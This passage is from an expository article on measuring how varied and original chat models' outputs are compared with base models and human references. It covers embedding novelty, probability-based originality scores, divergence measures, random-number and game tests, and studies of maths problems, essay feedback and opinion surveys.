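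Saakyan and colleagues also tested the Creativity Index on a separate set of passages that experts had compared in pairs. The index predicted which passage the experts preferred, but adding it to GPT-5's count of novel expressions did not improve on the count alone. A language model that reads the passage may therefore be a better judge than the index, although GPT-5 had difficulty identifying expressions that did not fit.

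Embeddings offer a way to stop paraphrases from counting as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the closest passage *d* in the training data:

novelty(y) = min over d of [1 − cos(y, d)]

Raw similarity to the training data depends on the text's subject and length, so the method divides it by the typical similarity of human writing that the model had not seen. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to its training data as new human text is. The method was applied to two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose pretraining data is public. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued human documents.

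Davydov and colleagues report that instruction tuning increased novelty on this measure too. In the tests on mathematics, factual questions and rewriting, they kept only answers that passed a check, so mistakes should not explain the increase. However, the largest model they tested has only 1.7 billion parameters, and embeddings can make different ideas on the same subject look alike.

### Originality from model probabilities

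The context-based score for value and originality, or CoVO, needs no reference collection. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, calculate it from a language model's probabilities for a request *z* and an answer *x*:

CoVO = λ_v log p(z|x) − λ_o log p(x|z)

The first term is high when the model assigns high probability to the request given the answer, which suggests that the answer does what the user asked. The second is high when the answer is improbable given the request. The weights λ_v and λ_o balance the two terms. The score averages log-probabilities over tokens so that length doesn't dominate, and another version compares each token with the most likely one at that point.

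Take three invented answers to a request for a coffee joke, with both weights at 1 and typical probabilities per token:

| Answer | p(request given answer) | p(answer given request) | CoVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mugging joke | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| A new joke | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Random words | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The new joke scores higher than the old one, as it should, but the random words score higher than both. Franceschelli and Musolesi saw failures of this kind when they trained models only to raise the score. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model largely prevented them.

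With that penalty, training on CoVO increased the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model's distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 4.3 to 7.1 out of ten, and its utility from 3.9 to 4.9. A Qwen model gained much less. The researchers have not yet tested whether the CoVO score agrees with human judgments of creativity.

CoVO's originality term measures how improbable a text is under one particular model. If a chat model no longer produces a phrase that is common on the web, it will score that phrase as original. A base model's probabilities are closer to how common a text is in existing writing, so a comparison of chat and base models should use the base model to score both sets of answers.

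### Comparing a prompted chat model with its base

All these measures except the definition in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* score each answer separately, so repetition does not lower the average. Ten copies of the dentist metaphor score the same as ten different metaphors of equal originality. A prompted chat model could therefore match or exceed its base model's average originality while giving the same answer every time. Padmakumar and colleagues collected only one output per prompt, so one cannot tell from their data whether the chat model repeated itself.

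An originality score can, however, show how much of a base model's variety consists of other people's text. Franceschelli and Musolesi had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write poems and compared them with about 84,000 public-domain poems. One output shared an unbroken run of 149 tokens with an existing poem. A base model that reproduces a different existing poem on each call scores well on every measure of variety among its answers. A chat model that wrote new poems might score lower, but few users would want a prompt to restore this kind of variety.

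Researchers could separate these cases by grouping each model's answers by idea and counting only the groups whose idea does not occur in the reference text. The stock metaphors about time would score 0 and the dentist 1. None of these studies made such a count, and none applied an originality score to list prompting or verbalized sampling, so it is unknown whether the additional answers from those prompts are new or only less common clichés.

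## Comparison with a known or human distribution

A count of ideas does not show whether a prompted chat model gives each idea as often as its base model does. Suppose that both models tell only the five puns from set B, with these frequencies:

| Pun | Base | Prompted chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mugged | 40% | 5% |
| Roasted | 30% | 10% |
| Grounded | 15% | 15% |
| Latte | 10% | 30% |
| Steamed | 5% | 40% |

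Both distributions have an entropy of 1.39 and an effective number of 4.0, so the chat model retains 100% of the base model's diversity. But the pun it produces most often is the one the base model produces least often.

A divergence compares two distributions answer by answer. With p for the target's probability of each answer, q for the model's and m for the average of the two, the usual choices are

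total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

Jensen–Shannon = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

For the puns, total variation is 0.55, so 55% of the chat model's answers would have to change to match the base model. The KL divergence is 0.95, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 out of a possible 0.69. Unlike the other two, KL becomes infinite if the base model produces even one pun that the chat model never does, which can easily happen in a small sample.

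All three require sorting both models' answers into the same classes. A simpler check only requires judging whether two jokes share a pun. Two base jokes share a pun 28.5% of the time, as do two chat jokes, but a base joke and a chat joke share one only 12% of the time. If the two models had the same distribution, these three rates would be equal.

### Random numbers and games

A request for a random number has an exact target distribution, unlike the US-states test, whose target was estimated from web text. West and Potts asked the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models, and four chat versions of each, to pick one integer from 0 to 10, with each integer equally likely. They measured the distance from a uniform distribution with Pearson's χ², which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the 11 integers.

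The χ² values were roughly ten or more times as large for the chat versions as for the base models. The chat versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin. Larger models were further from uniform than smaller ones, and this was true of the base models too.

West and Potts raised the temperature of each 8-billion-parameter chat model until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers the chat models generated were still less uniform than the base model's, apparently because much of the added entropy went to tokens that were not valid answers.

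Asking for ten numbers in one reply made every model's numbers more uniform, and three of the four larger chat versions then came closer to uniform than their base model. This is mainly because they avoid repeats, whereas ten independent uniform draws from 11 numbers contain a repeat in all but about one in 650 sequences (11!/11¹⁰ = 0.15%).

In games, opponents can exploit such patterns. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each move a third of the time, which gives the highest possible entropy, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the cycle. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the most likely of seven hiding places. The share of rounds lost is therefore roughly the average probability of the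 model's most likely choice.

The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter models. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model | χ², sequences of ten | Rock-paper-scissors rounds lost | Hide-and-seek rounds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random play | – | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| Base | 29.2 | 49.4% | 24.5% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 21.8 | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 22.9 | 55.2% | 65.1% |
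| Tulu 3, final | 18.3 | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Meta's chat version | 43.6 | 67.1% | 69.0% |

In hide-and-seek, the base model was much less predictable than any chat version. The result for rock-paper-scissors is less clear. West and Potts rank the base model first because its wins minus losses came to −15.0 points, compared with −21.3 for the SFT model. But the SFT model lost slightly fewer rounds. The base model scored higher because it won more and tied less, and the split between wins and ties depends on how a model divides probability among its less likely moves, not on how predictable its most likely move is. In this game, predictability clearly increased only in the later training stages.

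Nobody can specify the correct distribution of poems, so West and Potts used human ratings for poetry. They ran contests on four topics, each with five poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model, five from the final Tulu 3 and five from Meta's chat version. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, with 60 comparisons per contest.

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If each model were equally likely to win on each topic, this would happen about once in 81 times. The base model never wrote the most pleasant poem, and its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, which fits the theory that training on people's preferences favours familiar text.

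Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, and the published results emphasize the winners, so they provide little evidence about a typical base-model poem. The raters also judged originality by impression. The winning poem about sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", in the style of much older verse, and a reader can't tell from such a line how closely it follows existing poems.

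### Choosing with a random string

A prompt can also make a model sample from a distribution that the user specifies. In the random-string method of Misaki and Akiba, the model writes an arbitrary string and then uses it to choose an answer. One common procedure adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division. For example, the codes for "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. To choose heads with a probability of 30%, the model could divide the sum by 10 and answer "heads" if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so the answer is "tails".

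The string does not have to be perfectly random, because adding many characters evens out their biases. For a choice among M equally likely options, where M is prime and the characters are independent, Misaki and Akiba prove that

total variation from uniform ≤ ½ √(M − 1) · Π 2dᵢ

where dᵢ is the total variation between the remainder of character i and a uniform distribution. With three options and a dᵢ of 0.25 for every character, ten characters reduce the bound to 0.0007. The bound is useless if dᵢ is 0.5 or more throughout. A finite number of answers adds sampling error.

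Five chat models each made 100 choices, and the test was repeated ten times. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the requested distribution, multiplied by 1,000, without and with the random string. In the last column, one of nine options has a probability of 36% and each of the others 8%.

| Model | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 111.5 → 3.5 | 297.3 → 44.9 |
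| GPT-4o | 15.6 → 4.4 | 117.3 → 9.6 | 290.3 → 34.2 |
| o4-mini | 3.3 → 0.9 | 86.1 → 13.1 | 61.6 → 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 109.5 → 2.5 | 260.6 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 → 3.0 | 69.6 → 1.5 | 138.2 → 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o's score of 117.3 on the 30/70 coin, with no variation between runs, is exactly what a model would get by choosing the 70% option every time. A model that ignored the stated probabilities and split its answers evenly would score about 21, which is much closer to the target, but its answers would be more varied than they should be. Even a random number generator does not score zero, because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly.

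This method produces independent answers, unlike a list. It also worked when the model could not see its earlier moves. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that tracked both players' histories, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even when it used the random string but lost when only told to vary its moves. The method depends on the model doing the arithmetic correctly, and Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail.

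Misaki and Akiba compared the method with other prompts and a random number generator, but their main experiments did not include a base model. Open-ended requests don't specify which answers are possible or how likely each should be. On NoveltyBench, DeepSeek-R1 usually listed its own candidates and used the string to pick one, although for creative requests it more often filled in parts of a template. The string can make the pick fair, but the candidates still come from the chat model. On the WildChat requests, the method raised the number of distinct answers from 3.4 to 5.3 out of eight, a large gain, but there is no reason to expect the answers to follow the base model's distribution.

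### Maths problems and essay feedback

When no exact target exists, researchers can use people's answers as the reference. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared the output of six chat models with 1,477 maths problems from a US school curriculum and 3,021 comments on student essays by 61 experienced teachers. They tested direct prompting, verbalized sampling and a list prompt that asked for 20 responses with "diverse instructional values".

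The study measured diversity with self-BLEU and average embedding similarity, both of which fall as diversity rises. It also sorted the maths problems and essay comments into categories based on educational research. The nine types of maths task include computing an answer, constructing a graph or equation, connecting two representations and analysing someone's reasoning. The five types of essay revision range from mechanical corrections to evaluating whether an argument works. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned the labels, and people agreed with it on 88% of 100 sampled maths problems and 96% of 100 sampled essay comments.

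The table shows the two diversity scores for maths problems by the study's two frontier models.

| Measure and model | Human | Direct | Verbalized | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, GPT-5.2 | 0.394 | 0.852 | 0.516 | 0.555 |
| Self-BLEU, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| Embedding similarity, GPT-5.2 | 0.347 | 0.651 | 0.391 | 0.403 |
| Embedding similarity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.536 | 0.342 | 0.342 |

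With either diversity prompt, Gemini's problems were as varied as the human ones by embedding similarity. But part of the frontier models' improvement was superficial. When Tan and colleagues replaced names and numbers with placeholders, the models' self-BLEU gain in maths shrank by 25% to 51%.

Even with the diversity prompts, the mix of categories in the models' output differed from the human mix. Computation made up 49% of the human problems. Averaged over models, it made up 81% of the models' problems under direct prompting and 64% with the diversity prompts. Problems that required students to analyse reasoning or connect representations each made up less than 1% under direct prompting, and the diversity prompts barely changed their shares. In essay feedback, 48% of human comments asked for mechanical corrections, compared with 73% of the models' comments. The diversity prompts reduced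 the models' share by only 9%.

Tan and colleagues conclude that diversity prompting and post-training can raise diversity scores while "further concentrating" output in practices that are already too common. Their averages for the prompts do not support "further", because the gap between the model and human shares of computation problems fell by 53%, from 32 points to 15. This is equivalent to total variation from the human distribution falling from 0.32 to 0.15 if all other types are combined, which can hide remaining differences. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the prompts varied the common types of task without bringing back the rare ones.

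Post-training on human examples did even less for the mix of maths categories. It improved two smaller chat models' scores for lexical and embedding diversity on average, but computation and construction still made up 96% of their problems. For essay feedback, fine-tuning overshot the human rate in some categories. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the fine-tuned models' comments, compared with 27% of the human comments in their training data. These models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did, including in stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

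### Models that are more varied than people

A model can also give more varied answers than the people it is meant to imitate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is C(p) = Σ p² for answer probabilities p. It divides the model's value by the target's, so a ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too varied.

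For a single model, a rearrangement of their formula is

C(q) − C(p) = Σ (q − p)² + 2 Σ p(q − p)

The squared differences always add to the model's measured repetition. The other sum is negative if the model gives the target's common answers less probability than the target does, and it can outweigh the squared differences. For the coffee puns, the two parts are 0.325 and −0.325, so they cancel and the collision ratio is 1 even though the distributions differ greatly.

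Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of p and q differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q). A model close enough to the target in KL divergence must therefore have nearly the same diversity as the target. But a model can match the target's diversity without being close to it, as in the pun example, where the collision probabilities are equal and the KL divergence is 0.95.

The study tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of a question's listed answers. The paper calls the models "base models" before they were fine-tuned on survey responses, but all four had already been trained to follow instructions. Before this fine-tuning, three models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 had ratios between 0.99 and 1.10, close to the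 human level of 1.

That model's answers still did not match people's. For every combination of model and survey, the median total variation before fine-tuning was at least 0.318, so on a typical question, roughly a third or more of the probability was on the wrong answers. The median ratio can also be near 1 when a model is too varied on some questions and not varied enough on others. After training on all the available responses, the median ratios were between 0.99 and 1.02, and total variation fell to between 0.06 and 0.11. Training on small amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the same Qwen model's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

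The clearest cases of excess variety came from programming. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of models' Python programs with that of human solutions to 2,647 problems. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models more varied than people and both Gemma models less varied. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from wrong answers, as in comparisons with base models.

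### The base model as a standard

Restoring a base model's diversity and matching a human distribution are different goals. Suppose people's answers have an effective number of 3, measured as 1/C(p), and a base model's answers have an effective number of 4. A prompt that raises the chat model from 1.5 to 4 fully restores the base model's diversity, but it also makes the chat model more varied than people, with a collision ratio of 0.75. A prompt that raises it only to 3 would match human diversity but reach 75% of the base model's effective number.

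A chat model can also match the target better by being more diverse than its base model. Since the Llama base models favoured 7, a chat model that produced uniformly distributed numbers would have higher entropy than its base model and be closer to the target. But on a survey question where nearly everyone agrees, extra variety is an error.

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Skobelev and colleagues tested a pretrained base model, so their results do not show how much base models' answers differ from people's on these tasks. A base model learns from web text, and people who write about a subject online may differ from those who answer a survey about it. The base model is still the right reference for measuring what post-training changed, but a user who wants to simulate public opinion needs data from the public.

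### How researchers gather human answers

A human reference depends on what people were asked to do. In the teaching study, each human-written maths problem was for the end of a single lesson, whereas the models received a summary of a whole unit. Some of the human variety may therefore come from differences between lessons, which the models were not given. Tan and colleagues also removed problems that depended on images or tables, so the human sample may contain too few tasks about reading or connecting representations.

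Quality filters can narrow the reference too. The language models used to judge essay feedback rejected some legitimate human comments, including personal praise and very short corrections such as "comma after to". Tan and colleagues found that these judges often penalised forms that were rare in model-written feedback. The researchers reduced the problem by reviewing the rejected human comments by hand. A study that relied on the judges alone would have removed some of the variety it was meant to measure.

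The comparison also depends on which people are sampled. NoveltyBench's eight human answers per prompt came from authors at one institution. Skobelev and colleagues had far more respondents and compared models with people in the same demographic group, using only questions and groups with at least 60 answers. However, they counted every respondent equally instead of applying survey weights, so their human distribution describes the respondents and may not match the population.

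Newer human samples may contain text written by language models. Schaeffer and colleagues lack a human baseline for metaphors because they suspected that most of their crowd workers' answers came from models. Suppose people compare time to a river in 30% of their answers and a chat model does so in 85%. If 40% of the workers submit the chat model's answers, rivers make up 52% of the supposedly human sample. The gap between the model and the reference then shrinks from 55 percentage points to 33, which makes the model's answers look closer to human answers than they are.

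Older data avoids most of this problem. The programming solutions and two of the three surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the third survey runs from 1972 to 2024. But a model may have been trained on public data, which is a particular concern for the openly available maths curriculum and programming solutions. The model could then reproduce specific human answers from memory, which would make its distribution look more human on those tasks than on new ones.
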